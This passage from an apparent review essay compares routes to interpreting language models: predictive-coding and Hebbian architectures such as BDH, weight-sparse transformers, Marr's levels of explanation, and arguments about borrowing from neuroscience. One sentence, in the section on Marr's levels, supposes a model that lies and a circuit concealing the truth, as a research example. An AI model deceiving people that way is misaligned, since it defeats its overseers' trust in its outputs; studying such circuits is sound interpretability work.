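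The learning rule may matter as well. *The memory systems of the human brain and generative artificial intelligence* (Rolls, 2024) contrasts the local associative rules of the hippocampus with deep learning. Under a local rule, a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Deep learning uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through every layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Rolls uses the contrast to argue that brains and generative AI compute in very different ways. It also suggests that brain-like models might be easier to explain, because a locally learned connection reflects the activity of its two neurons, whereas a weight set by backpropagation depends on the values of all the other weights at the time.

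A local learning rule is not enough to make a model readable. Hopfield's 1982 network uses one, but its connections are unreadable because all its memories share them. A readable model would also have to keep its memories from sharing connections.

### Predictive coding and the proposal of Rao and colleagues

Predictive coding is a theory of the cortex in which learning is local. In its simplest form, a higher neuron with activity r predicts the activity x of a lower neuron through a connection of strength w, and the lower neuron sends back

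error = x − w·r.

The higher neuron's activity, r, then changes quickly, by a·w·error, and the connection's strength, w, changes slowly, by b·r·error, where a and b are small numbers. Suppose w is 2, r is 3 and x is 8. The prediction is 6, so the error is 2. With a = 0.1, r rises to 3.4, the prediction rises to 6.8 and the error falls to 1.2. With b = 0.01, the original error also raises w to 2.06, so the next prediction will start a little closer to x. Both changes use only quantities available at the connection. Rao and colleagues note that, under certain assumptions, the changes to the connections converge to those backpropagation would make.

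A full model stacks many such levels, with higher levels representing more abstract causes. Each level combines the prediction from above with the error from below, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Experimenters have found neurons in the visual and auditory cortex that appear to encode predictions or prediction errors. This design is attractive for transparency because an error has a known meaning: it represents whatever the level above failed to predict. An investigator could in principle find the level at which a network's predictions failed and see what the network then revised.

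Language models already learn by predicting the next input and correcting their errors. Rao and colleagues think these models lack the other parts of recent predictive coding models, and propose adding three.

They would first separate predicting from acting, both of which a language model has to do through the same stream of tokens. A world model would take the current state and a possible action and predict what happens next, while a policy network would choose the action. Their example is a system that has to buy ripe avocados. A language model can write that an avocado is soft, but the proposed system would choose to press it, predict the sensation and compare the prediction with the result. If it bought a hard avocado, an investigator could check whether the world model had predicted the wrong sensation or the policy network had chosen badly.

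The second addition is a hierarchy of states and actions. A high-level goal such as going to the grocery store would set up lower-level networks for walking to the garage, driving and parking, each running until it finished or failed. The system could reuse these components in other tasks. Rao and colleagues would also replace the flat context window with buffers that work at several speeds and divide the input into events. If this worked as intended, one could see which sub-goal the system was pursuing and where one event ended and the next began.

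The third is an episodic memory that the model can write to as well as read from. Today's retrieval systems mostly fetch documents that others have stored. The proposed memory would save episodes that produced large prediction errors and replay combinations of them during an offline "sleep" phase to update the rest of the network. A log of what the system saved and retrieved would be useful evidence about why it gave an answer, but replay would gradually move the same information into the weights, where no such log exists.

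These gains in visibility are mostly inferred from the design. Rao and colleagues expect their components to provide "structured interpretable representations", but they spend much more of the paper on grounding, planning and energy use than on why people could interpret those representations. The paper is a perspective article and reports no experiment on the proposed architecture. Earlier programs based on the same theory have learnt to divide objects into parts and to navigate by hierarchical planning. The paper also cites early evidence that language models reason more coherently about the physical world when attached to a world model. Those results concern what the systems can do, and a more capable system could be just as opaque.

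The design also leaves much unexplained, because Rao and colleagues allow each state-prediction network to be a transformer, and a transformer labelled "world model" would be as hard to interpret as any other. An investigator could still record the signals that pass between components, but training might put information into them that the labels do not describe. It would therefore be easier to identify which component went wrong than to explain why.

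### Dragon Hatchling

The company Pathway has gone further and trained language models with a brain-like memory. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture, BDH, which has two kinds of connection between its neurons. Training sets the first kind, which then stay fixed. The second kind, which the paper calls synapses, start at zero and change as the model reads, so they are fast weights that hold its short-term memory.

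For each token, every layer computes two lists of neuron activities, x and y. No activity is negative, and most are zero in practice. The synapse between neurons i and j, with strength σ(i, j), changes by a Hebbian rule:

new σ(i, j) = u · [σ(i, j) + y(i)·x(j)].

Here y comes from one layer and x from the next, and u is a number slightly below 1 that makes old memories fade. To use the memory, the model computes

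a(i) = Σ_j σ(i, j)·x(j),

which is the total signal that reaches neuron i through the synapses. Fixed connections then turn these signals into the next y, with negative results set to zero.

Suppose the word "dollar" makes y(7) equal to 0.5 and x(12) equal to 0.8, and that u is 0.99. The synapse from neuron 12 to neuron 7 rises from 0 to about 0.40. If the two neurons are not active together again, it falls to about 0.14 over the next hundred tokens. Whenever neuron 12 becomes active in the meantime, it sends a signal to neuron 7. Kosowski and colleagues interpret the synapse as a temporary rule of inference that makes one idea more likely to come up when another does.

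Working through the sums shows that a is the sum of all the earlier y's, each weighted by how similar its x was to the present x and by how much it has faded. This is attention without the softmax, the same form of retrieval as in the hippocampal model of Whittington and colleagues. BDH is unusual because its attention operates on very long, sparse lists of positive activities, where an individual entry has some chance of being interpretable.

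The trained version, BDH-GPU, departs from this picture in two ways that affect its transparency. First, it never stores synapses individually. A full table for its 49,152 neurons would need about 2.4 billion entries per layer, so the model keeps a compressed version with 256 numbers per neuron, or about 12.6 million. Researchers have to reconstruct a synapse's strength from the record of neuron activity. Second, the neurons share those 256 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Superposition may therefore be common in the compressed memory even if it is rare among the sparse neurons.

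The second departure is that BDH's fixed connections, which encode what it has learnt about language, come from backpropagation. The Hebbian rule governs only what the model retains from the text it is processing. Kosowski and colleagues trained a version in which errors could not pass back through earlier tokens. It still learnt to model language to some extent, but it could no longer match concepts between languages when translating. By Rolls's criterion, then, only one of the working model's two kinds of learning is brain-like.

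#### Performance and activity

Kosowski and colleagues report that BDH rivals GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation tasks at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. In their detailed comparison, they trained models of 25 to 800 million parameters on European Parliament transcripts in English paired with Polish or Czech. They trained each model on about 1.2 billion tokens, with nearly the same settings throughout. The BDH variant that matched the transformer at every size added a gating mechanism and combined the outputs of all its layers to make predictions. The result is respectable for a new architecture, but it is weak evidence about how BDH would compare with today's largest models, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the task was narrow.

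Few of BDH's neurons are active at once, even without an explicit penalty on activity, and fewer still are active when the input is predictable. To measure this, the team trained a model with 65,536 neurons and four layers on strings of letters. Each string had a fixed opening of 13 letters, followed by a random eight-letter word that appeared eight times in a row. In layer 2, between 4.0% and 7.5% of the neurons were active while the model was memorising the word, and about 2.5% were active when the word repeated.

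The drop resembles what one would expect from predictive coding, because familiar input leaves less to correct. Investigators can use it as a rough sign of when the model is storing something new. But 1,600 active neurons are still a lot to explain, and the experiment used a single artificial task.

#### The currency synapse

The main evidence that BDH is readable comes from a model of about 38 million parameters, which the team trained to translate parliamentary transcripts between English and Spanish, Portuguese or French. They searched its reconstructed synapses for ones whose strength distinguished sentences that contained a concept from those that did not. One synapse grew stronger after mentions of currencies, and another after mentions of countries. Both did so in English and French, even when the words were quite different, as with "British Pound" and "livre sterling".

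To check the currency synapse, the team had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. They used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the synapse's values for the two groups. The test pairs every currency sentence with every politics sentence and counts how often the currency sentence has the higher value. It did in 2,368 of the 2,500 pairs (U = 2368), or about 95%. The probability of such a result by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴.

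The paper also gives a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, a measure that runs from −1 to 1. The usual formula gives a slightly higher figure:

(2 × 2,368 / 2,500) − 1 = 0.894.

The paper does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

Chance is a poor explanation for this result, even though a search through billions of synapses could turn up one that fits by luck. The team generated the 100 sentences to confirm a synapse it had already found, and multiplying the p-value by all 2.4 billion synapses in a layer still leaves it below 0.00003. That calculation treats the sentences as independent, which sentences from one chatbot may not quite be, but the p-value is low enough to leave a wide margin for error.

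The test does not show whether the synapse is monosemantic. A synapse that responded to money in general, or to exchange rates and trade figures, would also have been stronger for the currency sentences than for the political ones. To rule out these alternatives, the test would need to include sentences about budgets, prices and wages that name no currency.

#### How BDH does on the three tests

The currency synapse makes it possible to infer something about the text the model has just read, but an explanation of an output must also predict what the model will write. For example, "pound" can be a unit of weight or of money. If the currency synapse helps the model tell the two meanings apart, its strength before the word should predict whether the French translation refers to sterling. Kosowski and colleagues did not report a test of this kind for the synapse.

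The experiments on the currency and country synapses also measured their values without changing them. A direct test would be to weaken the currency synapse while the model translates a sentence about pounds, and check whether only its choice of words for money changes. Compression makes this harder, because editing the compressed memory to change one synapse also disturbs others whose directions overlap with it.

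The team did carry out a much coarser manipulation. They trained one copy of a translation model further on French and another on Portuguese, then joined the two sets of neurons side by side without any more training. The merged model was nearly as good as the two separate models at translating French and Portuguese into English, with losses of 0.40 and 0.39 compared with 0.36 and 0.34 (lower is better). When it translated from English, its losses more than doubled, and it mixed French, Spanish and Portuguese in the same sentence. The result suggests that parts of BDH are separable enough to combine, at least when they start as copies of the same model, but it doesn't show what any particular neuron or synapse contributes.

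BDH's weakest point is the lack of evidence about how much of the network can be interpreted. The researchers describe a few synapses they found by search, but don't say how many are monosemantic. A random sample would be more informative, since even a very opaque network could contain a handful of readable units among billions. They did map the strongest fixed connections in one part of a model with 8,192 neurons, and found 46,820 above the level of noise, out of about 67 million possible connections. These formed clusters, which might let an investigator study the network in pieces, though someone would still have to work out what each cluster does.

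Pathway's explainer *What emerges in trained BDH models* (August 2026) goes further, describing the statistical test as "proof of interpretability" and presenting meaningful synapses as a general property of the architecture. Its evidence is the same currency synapse and p-value, with no new count or intervention. A very small p-value makes it more certain that this one synapse responds to currency, but it doesn't show what the other synapses do.

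### Sparse neurons with several meanings

The general case for BDH rests partly on the idea that sparse activity leads to neurons with single meanings. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), reported that a sparse architecture alone did not prevent neurons from having several meanings.

The training objective helps explain why one neuron can come to have several meanings. Suppose a model has one spare neuron and two equally common contexts. The next token is always "a" in the first context and always "b" in the second, but without the neuron the model gives each token a probability of only 1 in 1,000. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, or about 6.9 in both contexts. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the loss there can fall to zero but remains 6.9 in the second, so the average is about 3.5.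 If the neuron responds to both contexts and splits the probability equally between "a" and "b", the loss is about 0.7 in each. Training will therefore favor the neuron with two meanings, even if no other neuron is ever active at the same time.

Adding neurons eases the shortage, and BDH has many more neurons than a transformer of similar size. But the argument shows that one can't infer from low activity that a neuron has a single meaning. BDH's developers would have to measure how common single-meaning neurons are.

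### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a different kind of sparsity. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so the model can't spread a concept widely. The architecture was otherwise close to GPT-2, and the researchers don't claim that it is biologically realistic.

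The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it when every other component's activity was replaced with its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same training loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value to copy the type of the opening mark to the last token. This is a small key-value memory, and in this case a person can follow every step of the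 retrieval.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues saw that this method should fail on long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.1, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list, but two among 40 give 0.05, so the model should treat the list as flat. The complete model made this error when they tested it on long lists. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability showed the long-list failure too.

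The evidence for these circuits is much better than the evidence for BDH so far. The account of the bracket circuit predicted specific errors that nobody would have guessed from the task alone. In intervention tests, the circuits also did the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity, and removing them from the intact model badly damaged its performance.

The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The string circuit was unusually tidy. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and some other components that the explanation leaves out have another 1,217. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, is only partly readable. Even with sparse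 weights, concepts in the more complex tasks were spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

Later work has begun to measure how far this readability extends. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied two complementary checks to single weights in sparse models trained on code and on simple stories. It found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. A similar count for BDH would strengthen the case for it. But a weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so an explanation of what it does in one setting may not cover the others.

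Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect the method to produce an interpretable frontier model, and hope at best to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

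The researchers have a partial answer to the objection that new architectures leave existing models as opaque as before. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model used in both experiments had only four layers, and the team calls these results preliminary, but the approach would let researchers use a readable model to study an unreadable one.

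### Whether biology or sparsity does the work

Weight-sparse transformers learn by ordinary backpropagation, without Hebbian memory or predictive coding, yet they have produced the most thoroughly tested explanations of any model in this section. This makes it doubtful that biological realism is what makes a network readable.

In the BDH paper, Kosowski and colleagues write that the selectivity of their synapses "stems directly from sparsity of neuron activations". They attribute that sparsity largely to engineering choices, including the very large number of neurons, attention without a softmax, and thresholds that set negative values to zero. An engineer could make all these choices without knowing anything about the brain.

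A defender of the biological approach can reply that sparse activity is itself an idea from neuroscience, since researchers described sparse coding in vision decades ago and have since studied it in smell. That seems historically fair, and it supports using brain-like design as a source of ideas that engineers can test one at a time. But it gives no reason to expect that other features of brains, such as Hebbian synapses or a hippocampus, would make a model more transparent.

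The Hebbian memory may make some outputs harder to explain. A transformer's cache keeps a separate key and value for every token, so when retrieval is clean, an investigator can trace an answer to a particular word in the prompt. A BDH synapse adds up contributions from the whole text, so its strength can indicate that currency came up recently, but strength alone cannot show which sentence mentioned it. The cache is therefore better for tracing where an answer came from, though the synapse might be more useful for identifying which concepts are active in the model.

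Existing comparisons cannot separate the effects of sparse neurons and Hebbian memory on readability, because BDH differs from a standard transformer in too many ways at once. An experiment could separate them by training four models of the same size on the same text, with and without sparse neurons and with and without a Hebbian memory, and then applying the same tests of meaning and intervention to a random sample of units from each. If the sparse models were equally readable with and without the Hebbian memory, their readability would be due to sparsity.

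## The view that neuroscience should lend its standards of explanation

Neuroscientists could help by showing what a good explanation of a network has to contain, even if engineers can make networks more readable without copying the brain, as weight-sparse transformers suggest. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers face problems that cognitive neuroscientists have already met and partly learned to handle. They think the remedies transfer whether or not transformers resemble brains, because both groups try to explain a complex system's behaviour by its internal parts.

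### Parts, activities and organisation

Vilas and colleagues start from a definition of mechanism given in 2000 by the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. A mechanism consists of parts, the activities those parts perform, and their organisation in space and time, which together produce the thing to be explained. Someone who removes a car's fuel pump and sees the engine stop has learned that the pump matters, but not that it moves fuel or that the fuel has to arrive before the spark.

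In many interpretability studies, researchers disable or patch components until they find a neuron or circuit that affects the output. They then call the result a mechanism without specifying what the component does or in what order the steps happen. Hu and colleagues describe this problem as a gap between causal relevance and causal role.

Vilas and colleagues accept incomplete accounts, which they call mechanistic sketches, as long as researchers know where the gaps are. Words such as "encodes" and "represents" can hide a gap, because they name an activity without describing it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that such a gap explains why editing facts where they seem to be stored does not always have the expected effect.

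The framework's example from neuroscience is speech processing. Researchers had long known which brain circuits it depends on, but they understood the individual regions better only after theorists proposed a sequence of computational steps that the regions might carry out. The example is somewhat favourable to the framework, since one of those theorists, David Poeppel, also helped write the framework.

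### Marr's levels

Researchers call Marr's three levels *computational* (what a system does and why), *algorithmic* (how it does it) and *implementational* (which parts do it). The sequence of steps belongs to the algorithmic level. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) repeats Marr's example of bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a particular animal produces it.

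*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case to Vilas and colleagues at about the same time. It uses a cash register to illustrate the levels of explanation. The register's task is addition. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from the right and carry the tens, or it might work in binary. Its parts might be gears or silicon. Knowing one level narrows down the others but doesn't settle them. A register whose wheels have ten positions probably works in decimals, and one that returned 8912 for 89 + 12 would not be adding.

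Vilas and colleagues return to an earlier, four-level version of the scheme, which Marr and Tomaso Poggio published in 1976. The extra level lies between the algorithm and the parts, and they use it for primitives, the basic operations that make up a system's algorithms. Their example is a key-value memory. Engineers specify the attention and MLP layers in advance, but a primitive can emerge in training, and the same primitive may appear in either kind of layer.

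They use factual recall as an example. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and the task as supplying a missing attribute. One candidate algorithm boosts the attributes associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, then adds up the boosts and picks the attribute with the highest total. "France" might boost "Paris" and "wine", and "capital" might boost "Paris" and "Rome". Lv and colleagues proposed a different algorithm, get_capital(X). Both algorithms return "Paris", so correct answers cannot show which one the model uses. Errors might, because only the additive algorithm would explain an answer that is French but isn't a capital.

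He and colleagues think that most interpretability research has concentrated on parts and neglected what the model is computing. In their example, researchers looking for a circuit that makes a model lie would first need a definition of lying that applies to a model, and some idea of what the model achieves by it. Otherwise they could easily mistake a circuit that reflects ordinary ignorance for one that conceals the truth. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also places mechanistic interpretability mainly at the implementational level. It suggests that researchers can also study the algorithm by observing how a model responds to different prompts.

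Not everyone accepts the scheme. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. For instance, taking an average weighted by similarity is both a step in an algorithm and a literal description of what an attention head does. This problem seems manageable, since researchers can still ask whether a different step would have produced the same output. Some researchers who use neural networks as models of the mind have raised a more serious objection, arguing that many human behaviours may have no explanation in terms of function. If that is also true of language models, there will sometimes be no short explanation of what a model is computing and why.

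### One prompt at every level

Vilas and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues as a good example of breaking a circuit into parts that each perform an activity. The study used the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

In this task, the model receives a passage that mentions two people and then names one of them as the giver. It has to return the other name. It probably does so because people seldom hand things to themselves in ordinary text, so the other name is a good prediction, and training rewards good predictions.

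**The algorithm.** A candidate close to the one Wang and colleagues proposed has three steps:

1. Detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Mark repeated names as ones to avoid.
3. Copy a name that has no such mark.

The primitives here are matching, suppressing and copying, and attention heads could carry out all three. A head at the second "John" would detect the repetition by matching its query to the key of the first "John". Another head, at the last position, would fetch that signal and change the copying heads' queries so that they score "John" lower. The copying heads would then attend mostly to "Mary" and write that name into the output.

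Some invented numbers show why the second step is needed. Suppose a copying head attends only to the three name tokens and scores each of them 2. Each token gets a third of the attention, so "John", which occurs twice, gets two thirds and is copied more strongly than "Mary". If the second step lowers the score of each "John" token to −1, "Mary" gets about 0.91 of the attention.

The model's behaviour could refute this algorithm. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, and John gave a drink to", the right answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so the algorithm marks both and the model should have no preference. A rival algorithm that marks only the giver would still put about 0.95 of the attention on "Mary", given the same numbers. If the model answered "Mary" as confidently as before, the repeated-name algorithm would be wrong, even if the heads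 seemed to fit it well.

A finding about the parts could also refute it. Each layer of a transformer can use only what lower layers have computed. If the only heads that detect repetition were in higher layers than the copying heads, the copying heads could not be using their signal. Attention in these models is also limited to the current and earlier tokens, so nothing computed at the first "John" can depend on whether the name appears again. This rules out any algorithm that needs to mark the repetition at that point.

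The algorithm limits what one can claim about an attention head. If a head copies names, forcing its attention onto "John" should make "John" more likely. If the head still made "Mary" more likely, "name-copying head" would be the wrong label, even if disabling the head made the model's answer wrong.

The description of the task can also be wrong. In the original prompt, Mary is both the recipient and the first person mentioned, so a model that always returned the first name would look just as competent. Swapping the names in the opening clause, to "When John and Mary went to the store", would expose such a model. Vilas and colleagues therefore distinguish the behaviour researchers observe from the capacity behind it, which may turn out to be an uninteresting shortcut.

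Proponents of this view want tests of this kind to be severe, meaning that a false account would very probably fail them. One way to check is to apply the same method to a system whose known design lacks the supposed mechanism and see whether the method shows that it is missing. Another is to compare the trained model with an untrained one. If disabling an attention head leaves the answer unchanged, that is weak evidence that the head wasn't contributing, since other heads can compensate for its loss.

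### Starting from the parts or from the task

The name example works from the top down, starting with a task and looking for parts that could do it. Many interpretability researchers prefer to work from the bottom up, describing the parts first and building towards the behaviour. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish mechanistic interpretability, argues for this approach in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023).

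Olah concedes that studying small pieces "without an a priori theory" is a strange choice. He defends it by arguing that people who start with a plausible idea about a neural network are easily misled, because so much of the computation correlates with whatever they are looking for. In his example, an image model has a detector for dogs' heads, and the layers just before it have separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on one of those layers will find a "dog detector", although the network has not yet combined the parts.

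Statements about small circuits can be checked almost like mathematical statements. Olah compares them to axioms, which mathematicians rarely work from but can always return to. He expects theories about larger structures to come later, once there is a foundation to test them against.

Vilas and colleagues reply that even bottom-up research starts with a theory, because the researcher has to choose which components to examine, which inputs to try and what to count as a meaningful response. Some researchers, for example, assumed that single neurons were the right unit until work on superposition suggested otherwise. Such assumptions are harder to test when they are left unstated. Bottom-up studies also tend to begin with small networks and simple tasks, and their results may not carry over to large networks.

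Vilas et al. draw a warning from efforts to map the brain's connections, such as the Human Connectome Project. Supporters hoped that regularities in the wiring would reveal how cognition works. Vilas et al. cite the verdict that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered", and give two reasons. Circuits seldom correspond one-to-one with cognitive functions, and researchers cannot search a map that large without assumptions about what to look for. He et al. mention the worm *C. elegans*, whose full wiring diagram was not enough alone to explain its behaviour. The worm may be the closer parallel to a language model, whose weights are a complete wiring diagram from the start.

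However, connection maps have achieved more than this suggests. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, credit them with "remarkable progress", especially in flies, where they have helped explain parts of the visual system and a ring-shaped circuit for navigation. The navigation circuit supports combining these maps with theory, because theorists had proposed ring-shaped circuits for the sense of direction before anyone mapped the one in flies.

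The two positions are also closer than their labels imply. Olah wants to work at a level where claims can be checked, while Vilas and colleagues, who favour combining bottom-up and top-down approaches, want the claims themselves to be better. In the dog example, the probe is misleading because it cannot distinguish a dog's head from a collection of its parts. One could try to separate the two with pictures in which the snout and eyes are in the wrong places. Bottom-up caution reveals the need for this control, and designing it requires a hypothesis about what a true detector would compute.

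### What neuroscientists recommend

Mineault and colleagues, most of whom work at neuroscience institutes and universities, reviewed how their field might contribute to AI safety. They advise working at all of Marr's levels because it is hard to know in advance which details matter. For interpretability, they recommend borrowing methods that researchers have seldom applied to AI, such as connection mapping and dynamical systems analysis, which studies how a system's state changes over time. Dynamical systems analysis has no clear use in a standard transformer, so they suggest trying it on state-space models, which carry a running state from one token to the next. They also propose building sparse and modular networks that are easier to interpret, which is part of the case for new architectures.

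Another recommendation is to define "interpretable" more precisely, perhaps by minimum description length, which favours the shortest description that accounts for the data. This could quantify the trade-off between a full list of the model's multiplications and a short but incomplete summary such as get_capital(X).

Mineault and colleagues are fairly restrained about the benefits. Many of neuroscience's tools were developed to handle noisy and partial recordings, which aren't a problem with language models. They also concede that interpretability researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights, and they think neuroscientists could make more use of methods from AI.

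Olah has since asked neuroscientists for help directly, in a video keynote on the opening evening of COSYNE, the main annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience, in March 2026. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a blog post by a neuroscientist who attended, he described Anthropic's work on concepts and emotions inside its models and said there were "two to three years" to influence the impact of AI. He argued that brains and language models both have neurons, but the models are easier to study, so researchers who cannot understand the models probably cannot understand the brain either.

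The attendee accepted both points but thought they were ill-suited to the audience. According to the attendee, neuroscientists who mainly wanted to study intelligent systems have tended to move into AI already, and those who remain want to understand animals and brains. The audience applauded an openly hostile question. This account comes from one person's notes on a talk that Olah asked not to have posted online, and it is better evidence of the difficulty of recruiting neuroscientists than of the value of their methods.

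### Whether the framework has led to discoveries

Vilas and colleagues mostly used their framework to reorganise existing results, so it is unclear whether it helps researchers find new ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) comes close to an example of this. Modular addition works like a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Earlier studies had disagreed about how small networks learn to do it. The paper reports that circuits that look different carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, and it cites Vilas and colleagues' advice to look for what stays the same across levels.

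But the paper calls Marr's levels a "retrospective lens" and says its main analysis did not formally use them. The levels helped explain why earlier studies had disagreed, but the result does not seem to have depended on them. The paper also classes its "universal abstract algorithm" as a computational-level finding, although Marr placed algorithms one level below that. So even researchers who favor Marr's levels may apply them differently.

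Other researchers have met the framework's standards without mentioning it. Gao and colleagues, for example, worked out the bracket circuit's algorithm from its parts, then used the algorithm to predict an error, which they confirmed. Vilas and colleagues could fairly call this an ideal multilevel explanation, but it also shows that careful researchers can produce one without the framework.

Standards of explanation exist largely to stop people from accepting bad explanations, so counting discoveries may be the wrong way to judge them. Better evidence would be cases in which researchers withdrew or corrected a claim because it conflicted with findings at another level. Vilas and colleagues are modest about the practical stakes, describing the safety benefits of interpretability as "currently more speculative" than those of better training data.

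Why a model computes what it does is a neglected question that also remains largely open. In *Interpretability*, the abstract of a talk given in August 2026, Batson (2026) writes that his team at Anthropic has found many phenomena in trained models and traced some of them to specific vectors and matrices. He adds that "today, we lack a strong theory" of how the data, the model and the training process give rise to them. Marr's levels make it easier to see that this explanation is missing, but they can't supply the theory.

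## The view that language models are better studied directly

Studying language models directly, without studying brains, might produce the theory Batson says is missing, which would explain why trained models compute what they do. Few people defend this whole position. The four main arguments for it come from researchers who disagree about much else, and some of them also work with neuroscientists or want to. Olah made the first argument and has since asked neuroscientists for help. The second is based on Konrad Kording's experiment on a computer chip, and Kording also co-wrote *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which calls for investment in research that joins neuroscience and AI.

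### Access to every part

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. An interpretability researcher can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs and return to the same neurons later, while a neuroscientist gets noisy recordings of only some of a brain's neurons and loses access to those neurons when the probe comes out or the animal dies. A network's weights also show how strong each connection is and whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other, which even a complete wiring map of a brain would not show. Researchers at different institutions can also study the same network. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know neuron 447 in one layer of the image model InceptionV1 as a car detector.

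Interventions are easier too. An experimenter can silence one neuron, force it to be active or change a single weight, then run the same input again. Olah cites a team that rewrote a large part of an image model from scratch and put the new version into the original model. If a model still works after such a replacement, whoever wrote the new part must have understood the old one fairly well.

Some of these advantages are smaller for language models. InceptionV1 reuses its weights across an image, so Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct neurons in its early layers, few enough for one person to look at them all. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million. A transformer also reuses its weights at every token, but even GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and current models are far larger.

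*The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine studying AI systems under the limits brain scientists face. They can't copy, pause or rerun the systems, and they have at most ten electrodes for each one, all much larger than the circuits they want to measure. Few readers would expect to learn much under these conditions.

If explanations should start from the better-known system, neuroscience looks like the wrong place to begin. Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores keys, but they have to infer this from indirect evidence, such as experiments on birds and rats, whereas anyone can download GPT-2 and print the keys its attention layers compute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah instead compares interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program,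 with the weights as the program and the architecture as the machine that runs it.

The usual reply is that access to every part of a system does not guarantee understanding it, as with the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram did not explain its behaviour. The worm is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because biologists never had the kind of access that Olah describes. The map they published in 1986 includes nearly all the connections among the worm's 302 neurons, but it does not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.

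Language models themselves are better evidence for the reply, because their weights can be read in full. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano points out in *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter, that full knowledge of ChatGPT's connections has not brought a deep understanding of how it works. The situation in neuroscience is partly similar. Recordings have improved greatly over the past decade, but Ba (2025) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive".

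There is also a mathematical limit on what access can achieve. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on how the two fields are swapping methods, reports that the number of interventions needed for a complete account of a network's circuits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but there are about 2 × 10⁴³ ways to choose which of them to disable. Having to try them all is the worst case. Wang and colleagues found a useful circuit of 26 heads in that model after trying only a small fraction of the combinations, because they had some idea of what to look for.

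Good evidence therefore supports the reply's claim that access is not enough, but it doesn't show that theories of the brain are what researchers lack. Access is still a strong reason to test any theory of memory on language models, wherever it comes from, because experimenters can find out much faster if the theory is wrong.

### Neuroscience's methods on a chip

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether their methods give the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer for a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying the methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. Nearly identical versions of it ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console.

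Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so the experiments covered only the start of each.

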